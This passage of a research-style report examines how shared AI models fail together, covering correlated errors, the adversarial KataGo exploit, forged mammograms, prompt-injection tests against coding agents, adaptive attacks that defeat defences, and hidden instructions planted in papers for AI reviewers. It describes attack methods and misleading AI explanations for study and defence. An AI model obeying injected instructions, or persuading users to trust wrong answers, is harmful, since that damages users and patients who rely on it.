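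The harm also seems small. In the three-candidate example, it occurs only if the algorithm puts the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. A better algorithm than that leaves both firms better off. Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate a loss of about 4% in one two-firm case, and in a case with three firms each gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit for hiring markets of this kind, in which the firms' own choices always yield at least half the total value of the best possible arrangement. It concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in these markets. (No such ratio exists if some candidates cost a firm more than they produce, because the total can then turn negative.)

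This particular loss does not arise when clinics read scans, because they don't compete for correct diagnoses as firms compete for candidates. It could arise if hospitals shared an algorithm for choosing among the same few applicants for a surgical post.

### What the critics reject and what they keep

Raghavan later took a more sceptical view of the dangers. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) review the main objections to having one algorithm make all the decisions in a field, and compare this arrangement with "polyculture", in which different decision-makers use different algorithms.

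The best-known objection to monoculture is that it shuts the same people out everywhere, because an applicant rejected by one employer gains nothing by applying to others that use the same algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan answer that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one. With three candidates, two jobs and rankings drawn at random, each candidate is left out one time in three, whether or not the employers share a ranking. Even when they do share one, rejection by one firm doesn't mean rejection by all, since the runner-up for one job may be first in line for the next. Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that monoculture is more likely to exclude a whole social group. One biased algorithm can do that, but so can many unbiased ones if each ranks the group's members just below someone else. They add that discrimination is easier to find and remove when there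 is only one algorithm to examine.

This answer depends on the number of jobs being fixed. Hedden and Raghavan accept that the situation is different when there is no limit on how many people can succeed, and they leave medicine to future work. The number of correct diagnoses is not fixed, so when one model misses a patient's tumour at every clinic she visits, no other patient gains a diagnosis in her place. The exclusion objection is therefore stronger for the clinics than for the hiring markets the critics had in mind.

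Another objection to monoculture is that it reduces people's control over their own prospects. Applicants can't learn from one rejection and do better elsewhere, and they may put all their effort into gaming a single test. Hedden and Raghavan find that polyculture has drawbacks of this kind too, such as rewarding people who can afford to send many applications.

Hedden and Raghavan think the objections about information are more serious. Many independent algorithms can together draw on more information than one does. In a simulation with 1,000 candidates, firms whose algorithms made independent errors hired better people than firms that shared one equally accurate algorithm. But a single algorithm that averaged all the firms' estimates did better still, because every decision then drew on all the information. The weakness therefore comes from relying on one source of information, and a monoculture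 can in principle combine many. Hedden and Raghavan admit that this may be impractical. For instance, averaging every hiring manager's opinion would require asking them all, which the algorithm was supposed to make unnecessary.

The other informational objection is that monoculture stops people from finding out that they are wrong. Suppose doctors everywhere choose between two treatments, and always pick the one with the better record so far. If the better treatment has an unlucky start, everyone abandons it and no new results correct the mistake. If the doctors work in separate groups that keep their own records, another group may have better luck and keep using it. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, separate groups are more likely to produce the evidence that identifies the better option. They add that the failure is avoidable if some people experiment or ignore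 the recommendation, and that large online platforms do experiment. Clinics that follow an AI's "no tumour" face a similar problem, because they seldom order the biopsy that would show whether the AI was wrong.

### Do separately built models err separately?

The hiring models and the second-opinion calculations both treat different decision-makers as independent. Engineers once made the same assumption about separately written programs that vote on each answer, and Butler and Finelli warned about it.

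In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether independently written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simplified missile-defence problem, and the researchers ran each on a million random test cases. Six versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as independence would predict. At most eight failed together, which happened on two cases, so a majority vote of all 27 would have been right every time. Few projects can pay for 27 programs, though, and using two or three improves reliability much less than independence would suggest.

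Companies that build language models also work separately, but their models can give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in two public collections of multiple-choice results. Stanford's HELM had 71 models answering 14,042 questions, and a leaderboard on the model-sharing site Hugging Face had 349 models answering 12,032.

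| Collection | Same wrong answer when both models err | If wrong answers were picked at random |
|---|---|---|
| HELM | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

These figures cover only questions that both models got wrong. They do not give the chance that both err, which a clinic would need for the second-opinion calculation.

Shared origins explain some of the agreement. On Hugging Face, two models from the same company agreed about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and two with the same basic architecture about 8 points more. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for these links. For two models from different companies on HELM, their equation implies about 74% agreement if both are one standard deviation above average accuracy, and 52% if both are one standard deviation below. One Google model and one from the company Writer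 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

Shared errors also undermine the cheap and common practice of testing one model by having another grade its answers. The grader marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. In tests by Kim and colleagues, graders overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially ones from the same company. A clinic that used a second AI to audit its first could therefore get an error rate that is too low.

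They then simulated hiring with 20 models and real CVs. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. With 20 firms ranking at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a language model, about 20% got none, even with 20 different models. Some of those applicants were surely a poor match for the job, so the 20% is not all error. In a separate simulation, each firm could hire only one person. Of the language-model arrangements, giving every firm the same model was the worst at getting jobs to the best-rated applicants, and giving firms the latest model from each of five companies was the best. Those five models made more similar errors than a random selection, but they were more accurate, and the accuracy mattered more.

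The newest models in these tests are from 2024, and the tests used short, closed questions. The two 2026 models discussed earlier in this report also shared more errors with each other than with people.

### What counts as independent?

How much of this agreement is suspicious depends on how much we should expect, and Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that no neutral answer exists. (Garg also worked on the study of correlated errors.)

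Suppose two models take a test in which half the questions are easy and half are hard. Each is right on 95% of the easy questions and 45% of the hard ones, or 70% overall, and their errors are otherwise independent. Both will be wrong on about 15% of questions, not the 9% (30% × 30%) we would expect from overall accuracy alone, because their errors are concentrated on the same hard questions. Tempting wrong answers also make models more likely to err in the same way. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and 70% of the models that miss it choose the same one, while the rest split evenly between the other two. When two independent models both miss that question, they will pick the same wrong option 53.5% of the time, compared with 33% if wrong answers were spread evenly.

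Jo and colleagues reanalysed data from the same two collections using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability from the answers. Once they allowed for difficulty, the extra correlation between models shrank greatly, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

This may not mean that the models are close to independent, because the method estimates how hard each question is from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it simply look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have much in common, they found almost no excess correlation. It appeared as they added models from other companies, some of which got those "hard" questions right. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty and ability can explain away any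 pattern of agreement. They conclude that the HELM data can't settle the matter. On Hugging Face they do find some monoculture, because the models form two clusters that match who built them and not any difference in subject skills.

The hospitals in the earlier example need just as many beds whether every model misses a tumour because it is faint or because of a gap in their training data. But the cause affects what the clinics should do next. If only one family of models has the gap, the clinics have a reason to buy from another supplier. If the tumour is too faint for any model, and perhaps for any doctor, they would need a better scanner or a different test.

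### From AI forecasts to human ones

Correlated models could also make people's own judgements more alike. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for this effect among forecasters. Crowds often forecast well because their members' mistakes cancel out, but they would stop cancelling if everyone consulted the same AI.

In one study, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, about events that had already been decided. The error on each question was the model's probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Between pairs of models, these errors had an average correlation of 0.77, or 0.78 without the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. All three tended to overestimate the chance of "yes". If the models' errors are about equally large, averaging three forecasts with that correlation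 reduces random error only as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasts would. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1.3.

Spiro describes the three models as a single oracle with noise and compares their error correlation of 0.77 with the 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found to be typical for people. His measure overstates the problem, for much the same reason that hard questions do. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening and two perfect forecasters both say 30%. If it happens, both are off by 0.7, and if it doesn't, both are off by 0.3. Their errors have a correlation of 1 although neither made a mistake. A fair comparison would need human forecasters' errors on the same 568 questions. The models clearly made real mistakes too, since their average squared error was about twice that of the Metaculus crowd.

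Spiro tested whether the models' errors had reached people by looking at 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' later answers (a correlation of 0.20), but they also moved towards the truth. Once he allowed for that, the remaining shift towards the models' answers was small and could easily have been chance (*p* = 0.36).

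This is weak evidence that people are safe from the effect. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting a pull of the size it measured. The "after" forecasts were the first ones recorded from February 2023 onwards, so many were made when people had had ChatGPT for only a few months. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and the site's crowd forecast is a median, which a minority of people copying an AI would hardly move. In a last comparison, the crowd's errors resembled the models' pattern across subjects before ChatGPT but not afterwards. Spiro suggests that the models learned human biases from their training text, but the comparison covers five subject categories and includes only 60 questions from after the launch.

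### Does using several models help?

The clinics could reduce the expected loss by using different models. Suppose they split equally among ten models, each with a 1% error rate and errors independent of the others'. When one model fails, 100 clinics err instead of 1,000, and the hospitals can just handle that many. The average number of errors is still 10, but the expected loss falls from 91 a day to about 14, far below the doctors' 50.

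If half of each model's errors come from a blind spot that all ten share, every clinic errs at once on one day in 200, and the expected loss rises back to about 51, slightly worse than the doctors'. So the benefit depends much more on what the models have in common than on how many there are.

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, study when a developer with a single set of training data can produce several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case. Training involves random choices, such as the order in which the model sees the examples. If a different random choice would usually have given the right answer, training several models on the same data with different choices makes it unlikely that all of them fail. This works when the training method is stable, meaning that once the random choices are fixed, the trained model's answer on a case seldom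 depends on which sample of data it was trained on. The chance of a joint failure then shrinks exponentially with the number of models.

Extra models don't help if the error comes from the data. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a rare type of tumour, and a training set of 1,000 patients includes none of them, which happens 37% of the time. Nothing in the data distinguishes this type, so ten models trained on that set can all miss it as easily as one. Only more data helps, and by the rule of three it takes 3,000 patients to cut the chance of including none to 5%. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case no training method can avoid this need for more data. They warn that running several models gives false security unless the models are backed by independent data.

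Another option is to train two models on separate halves of the data. In one theoretical setting, where some model of the chosen type could be perfectly accurate, the two can both be wrong on the same case less often than a single model trained on all the data is wrong. Each may be less accurate than the single model, though. The loss in accuracy can be worthwhile for two clinics that give second opinions on each other's patients, but much less so for a clinic that only ever uses one of the models.

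Many developers start from the same pretrained model, which brings back the shared blind spot even if they adapt it on separate data. Suppose one pretrained model in 100 leaves every product built on it unable to recognise a certain tumour. The chance that two products both miss that tumour is 1 in 100 if they are built on the same pretrained model, and 1 in 10,000 if they are built on separately trained ones. Cohen and colleagues show more generally that sharing the starting model never lowers the chance of a joint failure.

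Buyers often can't check any of this, because companies keep their data and architecture private. But the clinics can run every model on the same scans and count the errors they share. Two independent models with 1% error rates would both err on about one scan in 10,000, so if they both err on 50 in 10,000, the second adds little. Kim and colleagues urge leaderboard operators to publish such counts, which need no data beyond what they already collect. The count covers only the kinds of scan in the test, so two models that both miss the rare tumour could still look independent if the test left it out.

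## What is average accuracy worth when an attacker chooses the cases?

A model that hundreds of clinics share is also a tempting target, because an input that fools it at one clinic will probably fool it at the others. Suppose the AI misreads one scan in a million and a clinic reads 100 scans a day. If nobody interferes, the clinic can expect an error about once in 27 years. But an attacker who has found one of the misread scans can submit it whenever they like, and the AI will be wrong each time, even though its average accuracy is 99.9999%.

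### Average case and worst case

Let P(*x*) be the chance of meeting input *x*, and e(*x*) the chance that the AI gets it wrong. The AI's average error rate is the sum of P(*x*) × e(*x*) over all inputs. Its worst-case error rate is the highest e(*x*) among the inputs an attacker can submit. The worst case doesn't depend on P(*x*), so fixing errors on common inputs can greatly lower the average error rate while leaving the worst-case rate at 100%.

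The rarity of errors still gives some protection, because the attacker has to find an input the AI gets wrong. But an attacker who had a copy of the AI, knew the right answers and tested 100 random scans a second would find one in about three hours on average. Using the AI's responses to guide the search can make it much faster. Researchers therefore often report how many tries, or how much computing, an attack takes.

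The clinic can add attacks to its expected loss. Suppose one scan in 1,000 comes from an attacker and always fools the AI, while the doctor misreads it no more often than any other scan. With their usual error rates, the AI makes about 11 errors per 1,000 scans and the doctor makes 50, so the AI is still better if all errors are equally bad. The doctor is better if a successful attack is more than about 42 times as bad as an ordinary error. The clinic can't rely on past records to estimate the share of attacks, though, because attacks, unlike rare tumours, will probably become more common if the clinic uses an AI they can fool.

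### Beating a superhuman Go program

KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go in 2023, learned mainly by playing against itself and is far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained another program, called an adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The training took about 14% as much computing as KataGo's own.

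KataGo examines many possible positions before each move. At 4,096 positions per move, it is much stronger than the best human players, but it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the adversary. At 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a powerful home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges certain large, ring-shaped groups of its own stones and lets the adversary capture them. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. That estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture, too late to give a person watching a useful warning.

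People could copy the method. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without any computer help. Pelrine won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat virtually anyone. Other players have since used the method against several other leading Go programs, so separately built systems shared this weakness. The adversary itself was less successful against other programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

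KataGo had been public since 2019 and many enthusiasts and professionals used it, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the flaw before. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about later experiments, KataGo's developer explains that ring-shaped groups seldom arise when the program plays itself, so it has too little data to learn them well, and what it learns from ordinary fights between groups does not carry over. The developer thinks there are many such flaws, and that an adversary settles on the first one or two it finds.

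### Three defences for Go programs

In December 2022, the KataGo project began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions that occur during the attack. The original adversary then lost nearly every game against the new versions at low search depths. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of 400 games against an improved KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move.

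Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was more of this practice, which later versions of KataGo had received. The second was nine rounds in which an adversary looked for new attacks and KataGo trained to resist them. The third was a new Go program they built on a vision transformer, a type of neural network that processes the board differently from KataGo's. In the table, the numbers in brackets are the positions that the defending program examined per move.

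| Defence | Against the original adversary | Win rates of newly trained adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on known attacks | Never lost | 91% (512), 56% (65,536) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Rarely lost | 81% (512), 42% (65,536) |
| Different neural network | Lost 2.5% of games (512) | 78% (65,536) |

Most of the new adversaries again exploited ring-shaped groups, with variations that make little difference to a human player. One found an unrelated flaw that led KataGo to repeatedly give away two stones for no benefit. Training the adversary that won 81% of its games took less than 5% as much computing as training the program it beat.

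The defences did make attacks harder. The same adversary won only 4% of games when its opponent examined 4,096 positions per move. Learning to resist a fixed attack also took much less computing than finding a new one, by a factor of 18 over the nine rounds. Tseng and colleagues think a Go program might become fully robust if finding many different attacks to train on took less computing.

A newer network design has reduced the weakness but not removed it. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Lin and colleagues (2024) combined KataGo's type of network with transformer layers. On 24 recorded games from the original adversary, the attack's chance of success fell from 70.44% to 23.91%. But all three defences in the table also did well against that adversary, then failed against new adversaries trained against them. Ju and colleagues did not train a new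 adversary against their network.

Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually easy to attack. But Go should favour the defender in other ways, because the rules limit what an attacker can do, the programs are far better than people, and they train against an opponent who is trying to win. If superhuman average play did not produce good worst-case play there, a clinic can't assume that a 1% error rate on scans means good worst-case performance.

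### Altered mammograms

Someone who breaks into a hospital's computers can change an image before the AI or the doctor sees it. A change too small for people to notice may make the AI misread the scan but leave the tumour visible, so a doctor who reads the scan herself can still catch the error. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, studied the harder problem of alterations that add a cancer to the image or remove one.

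Researchers trained an AI to detect breast cancer and tested it on 438 mammograms, 74 of which showed cancer. It classified 363 correctly. They then used a second AI to alter the images, and the diagnostic AI misclassified the altered versions of 251 of those 363, or 69.1%. It reported no cancer in 42 of the 44 images where it had previously found cancer, and reported cancer in 209 of the 319 images it had correctly cleared.

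These answers were wrong about the patients, but the AI may have read the images correctly, as when it finds no cancer in an image from which someone has erased it. A more accurate AI could therefore be fooled just as often or more, so the hospital would do better to check whether anyone has changed the file.

Five breast-imaging radiologists tried to spot the forgeries by eye. They labeled each of 436 images, half of them altered, as real, not real or unsure. They then studied 100 real images beside their altered versions and judged 440 new images.

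| Radiologist's experience | Altered images spotted, before / after training | Real images recognised as real, before / after training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% / 30% | 94% / 85% |
| 13 years | 51% / 65% | 65% / 49% |
| 12 years | 35% / 51% | 100% / 97% |
| 7 years | 71% / 70% | 94% / 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% / 27% | 61% / 65% |

Only the radiologist with 12 years' experience clearly improved. The one with 13 years' experience spotted more forgeries after training, but also rejected about half of the real images.

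Half of the images in the experiment were forgeries, but in a hospital the share would be far smaller. Suppose one image in 10,000 is altered. The radiologist who spotted 71% of forgeries also rejected about 6% of real images, so in 10,000 images that radiologist would raise about 600 false alarms and have a 71% chance of catching the one forgery. The colleague who spotted only 35% of forgeries but recognised the real images would be much more useful.

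The experiment used reduced-resolution images and tested a single AI, which recognised only 59.5% of the real images that showed cancer. The radiologists did not make diagnoses, and they had no patient records or earlier scans that might have exposed a forgery. But they knew they were looking for fakes. Doctors in a clinic would not be looking for them, and an attacker could also exploit their trust in the AI.

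### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

An AI agent uses tools to carry out tasks, such as reading web pages, sending emails or running programs. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material the agent will read. For example, a document might contain text that makes an email assistant delete its user's messages. The agent's success rate on ordinary tasks is weak evidence of how well it resists these attacks, because few ordinary documents contain hidden instructions.

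Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs in July 2026. Trajectory Labs tested two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, trying each one ten times. Outside a test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as financial fraud or the theft of private data.

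| Agent and setting | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, automatic checks on | 0% |
| Latest Claude models, no additional safeguards | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, automatic review on | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, full access | 19.03% |

For a score of zero, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 4%, counting only the 72 scenarios. Counting all 720 attempts per setting would lower it to about 0.4%, but the ten attempts at each scenario are not independent. The 4% bound applies only to attacks like those in the test.

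The percentages also measure how often single attempts succeed, but an attacker needs only one success per target. A rate of 5.83% means that 42 of 720 attempts succeeded, with ten attempts in each of 72 scenarios. Those successes could have come from as few as five scenarios or as many as 42. An attacker with ten tries per target would therefore have succeeded against between 7% and 58% of the targets.

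Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so no agent in the July test faced attacks designed for it. An attack's success against one defence may be a poor guide to its success against another. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) describes an experiment with 432 versions of an automated attacker and six defences for agents that learn by trial and error. The most damaging versions were mostly different from one defence to another. Attacks tuned to each agent in the July test could have succeeded more often and perhaps changed the agents' ranking.

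The test also left out the safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI build into their own browser extensions, and OpenAI updated its automatic review soon afterwards. Anthropic paid for the test and sells one of the products. In another test, the company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic's automatic check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Those attacks were deliberately hard, so the 7% does not estimate the miss rate in everyday use, but it shows that the zero in the July test depended on the attacks chosen.

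### Attackers who adapt

A real attacker can study a defence, try an attack and adjust it after seeing what happens. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences for language models in this way. Some were meant to stop hidden instructions, and others to stop users from getting forbidden content. Most of the designers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. One defence let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks but 96% of the adapted ones.

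Nasr and colleagues held a competition with over 500 participants and found that people were better attackers than the automated methods. On a selected group of scenarios, an automated search succeeded in 69%, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed attackers with a great deal of computing power, and they tested each defence on its own, whereas a company may combine several. Their figures therefore don't estimate how often real attacks succeed. They show, however, that a low success rate for a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a defence is secure. Designers often build a defence using known attacks, and a real attacker will look for one they didn't know.

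Newer models resist fixed attacks much better. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind report that fewer than 1% of the attacks collected in a public competition succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then built an attacker from 16 cooperating AI agents. In each of 100 scenarios, it had up to 320 tries at making a model take a harmless action that the user hadn't requested. The table gives the share of scenarios in which every try failed.

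| Model under attack | Weaker attacker, 150 tries | Strongest attacker, 150 tries | Strongest attacker, up to 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Three open-weight models | 3–7% | 1–5% | 1% |

The weaker attacker used Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the strongest used Gemini 4 Argon. A tester with only the weaker one would have concluded that Gemini 4 Argon was immune, but its score fell by a third against an equally capable attacker with enough tries. So a resistance rate means little without the attacker's strength and number of tries, just as an accuracy figure means little without its reference class.

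Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google normally runs outside the Gemini models, and chose harmless goals for the attacks so that a model's training against harmful actions would not protect it. Both choices make the attacks look more successful than they would be against a finished product. In a smaller test with Google's outside defences on, a version of the attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries against Gemini 3.6 Flash. The team did not attack any Claude or OpenAI model, so it is unknown how the agents in the July test would fare against such an attacker.

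A check that does not rely on a model may hold up better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attempts by an adaptive attacker to make models reveal secrets, using nine defensive set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was ordinary code that checked each response before the user saw it, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. An attacker can influence what the model writes, but not the rules the code applies. This works best when designers can specify exactly what to block. A clinic could use such code to stop an AI from sending patient records outside the hospital, but no simple rule will identify a wrong diagnosis.

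## How does predictable deference help an attacker?

To harm a patient by fooling a clinic's AI, an attacker also needs the doctor to accept the wrong answer. The attack's chance of success is the chance that the AI errs multiplied by the chance that the doctor then accepts its answer. A better average record makes the doctor more likely to accept a wrong answer, because it gives her a stronger reason to defer.

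Suppose the doctor reads every scan herself, errs on 5% of them independently of the AI, and, when they disagree, sides with whichever is more likely to be right. If the AI is right 80% of the time, she should keep her own view, because she is right in about 83% of their disagreements. An attacker who makes this AI clear a scan with a visible tumour succeeds only if she misses the tumour too, which happens 5% of the time. With the clinic's usual AI, which is right 99% of the time, she should defer to the AI, and the same attack then succeeds every time.

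The clinic still gains from the better AI, since ordinary errors fall from 5% of scans to 1%. If all errors are equally bad, the clinic is worse off overall only if attackers alter more than about 4% of scans. But attackers will choose the scans where an error benefits them most, and they can now count on the doctor to agree with the AI. Under preemption, the doctor would always agree, because changing the AI's answer would also change the doctor's belief.

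### Misleading explanations

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, tested whether a misleading explanation from an AI can preserve trust in a wrong answer instead of alerting the user to the error. Their 205 participants came from an American university and Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Each saw 40 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, along with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Ten answers were right and had valid explanations. The other 30 were wrong, and a language model had written explanations to support them. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating.

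| Main reason for the rating | Share of ratings of wrong answers | Average trust in wrong answers | Average trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 65% | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Own knowledge | 20% | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Attitude to AI | 14% | 4.03 | 3.98 |

Participants who judged by the explanation trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones. This comparison overstates the attack's effect, though, because someone who recognised a wrong answer from their own knowledge would usually have been counted in the second row. Across all ratings, the average was about 4.4 for wrong answers and 4.8 for right ones, still a small gap on a seven-point scale.

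The gap in trust between right and wrong answers depended heavily on the question. On easy questions, participants rated their trust in wrong answers at 3.69 and in right ones at 4.98. On hard questions, they trusted wrong answers more than right ones (4.73 against 4.53). The same was true in medicine and biology (5.10 against 4.76) and in business, but in mathematics, law and history they trusted wrong answers much less. So explanations misled people most where they were least able to check the answer, which is also where they have most reason to consult an AI. Flattery and emotional appeals generally worked less well than a neutral tone, so readers can't expect a misleading explanation to sound manipulative.

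The experiment measured stated trust, not decisions. The participants had nothing at stake in the answers, and probably few were experts in the subjects. The team had also discarded the least convincing explanations before the experiment. But three-quarters of the answers were wrong, which should have made participants more suspicious than users of a good AI would be. Even so, their average trust fell only from 4.9 to 4.5 over the 40 questions. Because the AI had such a poor record, we can't tell from the results how much a good record adds to the effect. The nearest evidence is that participants who began with strong trust in AI rated wrong answers higher than other groups did, although they also rated right answers above wrong ones by the widest margin.

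Fan and colleagues suggest having software check every figure and citation in an explanation and label those it can't verify, but they did not test this. A clinic could also withhold the explanation until the doctor has recorded her own reading of the scan.

### When people stop going along

The same three researchers had earlier reviewed what makes people rely on an AI. In *Position* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2025), they argue that security researchers have mostly ignored the person who acts on the AI's answer. By their count, only 9 of 9,275 papers on adversarial inputs dealt substantially with such people. They identify several factors that change how much damage an attack does:

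- **The AI's visible record.** People trust an AI more as they see it succeed, and a few conspicuous errors can lead them to stop using it. Repeated attacks can therefore defeat themselves.
- **Self-confidence.** People who are confident in their own judgement defer less.
- **Time pressure.** With a tight deadline, people tend to follow the AI without checking. With more time, they can verify its suggestions.
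- **Difficulty and risk.** The evidence conflicts on both. Some studies find more trust in AI on simple tasks and others on complex ones, and higher stakes seem to make people more willing to use AI in some studies and more cautious in others.

To illustrate the first factor, they simulated a person who stops relying on the AI after it does badly and returns after it does well. More frequent attacks did not always cause more errors, because they drove the person back to their own judgement. The simulation involved no real people and assumed that the person was right 90% of the time and the AI only 80%, so losing trust in the AI improved the decisions.

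If a few crude attacks made the clinic's doctor distrust the AI and ignore it altogether, her errors would rise from 10 per 1,000 scans to 50, even if she caught every attack. That may be enough for an attacker who only wants to cause harm.

### Hidden text in research papers

In peer review, researchers judge whether a colleague's paper deserves publication. Some reviewers give the paper to a chatbot and pass on its assessment as their own, so an author who can influence the chatbot can influence the review.

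In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that some authors had put instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, hidden from human readers. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 such papers on the preprint site arXiv and none on four other preprint sites. Ten asked only for a positive review. Three listed the strengths and trivial weaknesses that the review should mention. Lin regards 18 as a lower bound, since authors could include the text during review and remove it before making the paper public.

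It is unknown whether any of the 18 papers benefited. In one experiment that Lin cites, inserted text raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. In his own tests, hidden instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked the AI for critical comments. Authors may not need hidden text to raise their scores. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes an experiment in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI review scores by 0.45 points on average. No scan of the file would reveal this influence, and it is hard to draw a line between good writing and manipulation.

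Some authors defended the hidden text as a trap for lazy reviewers. The Decoder (2025) reports that a professor at the Korean university KAIST called the practice unacceptable and announced the withdrawal of one paper. It also reports that Waseda University in Japan defended the practice as a response to reviewers who use AI. Lin rejects the defence because a real trap would use an instruction that exposes the reviewer without helping the author, and the hidden instructions were all requests for praise.

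Publishers and conferences had no common rule on AI in peer review. Elsevier banned it, while Springer Nature allowed limited use if reviewers disclosed it. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) declared in its *Publication Ethics* that hiding text in a paper to obtain a favourable AI review is scientific misconduct even if reviewers are not supposed to use AI, just as offering a bribe is wrong even though the reviewer should refuse it. ICML had found a handful of cases among papers it had already accepted for 2025. With the conference about a week away, it judged rejection too severe and reported the authors to its oversight committee. For 2026, its *Peer-review Ethics* allows it to reject every paper an offending author has submitted, whether or not the co-authors knew.

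A ban on AI reviews would remove the attacker's target only if reviewers obeyed it. Lin thinks an outright ban is impractical and prefers controlled use. He cites another conference, AAAI, which began adding an official AI review to each paper's human reviews. The AI review has no score, so nobody can accept its verdict without reading its reasons.

### Checking a random share

Reviewing every AI answer carefully would take up much of the time that the AI saves. An alternative is to check a random share of the answers and punish anyone behind an attack. Game theorists call this kind of problem an inspection game, in which one side gains by cheating and the other can't practically check everything.

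Suppose an attacker gains *G* from a successful attack and loses *F* if a check exposes it. The clinic checks a random share *p* of the AI's answers, and a check catches a share *d* of the attacks it examines. The chance of exposure is then *pd*, and the attacker's expected gain from one attack is

(1 − *pd*)*G* − *pdF* = *G* − *pd*(*G* + *F*).

The attack doesn't pay once this is zero or less, which requires

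*p* ≥ *G* / (*d*(*G* + *F*)).

If the penalty equals the gain, the clinic must check at least 1/(2*d*) of answers. A check that catches 60% of attacks must cover at least 83% of answers. If it catches less than half, the required share is above 100%, so even checking every answer doesn't deter the attacker. The table also gives the required share for larger penalties.

| Penalty | Check catches 90% | Check catches 60% | Check catches 30% |
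|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the gain | 56% | 83% | Impossible |
| 4 times the gain | 22% | 33% | 67% |
| 9 times the gain | 11% | 17% | 33% |

A heavy penalty can make up for a weak check, which is one argument for letting a conference reject all of an author's papers if one contains hidden text. An author with five submissions would then risk all of them for the one acceptance that the text might bring.

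Random checks also limit the damage from attackers they don't deter. If the clinic checks 10% of answers and catches 60% of the attacks it examines, each attack has a 6% chance of exposure. Someone who repeats the attack 50 times has about a 95% chance of being exposed. An attacker who continues until exposed will succeed about 16 times first, on average.

### Where the model breaks down

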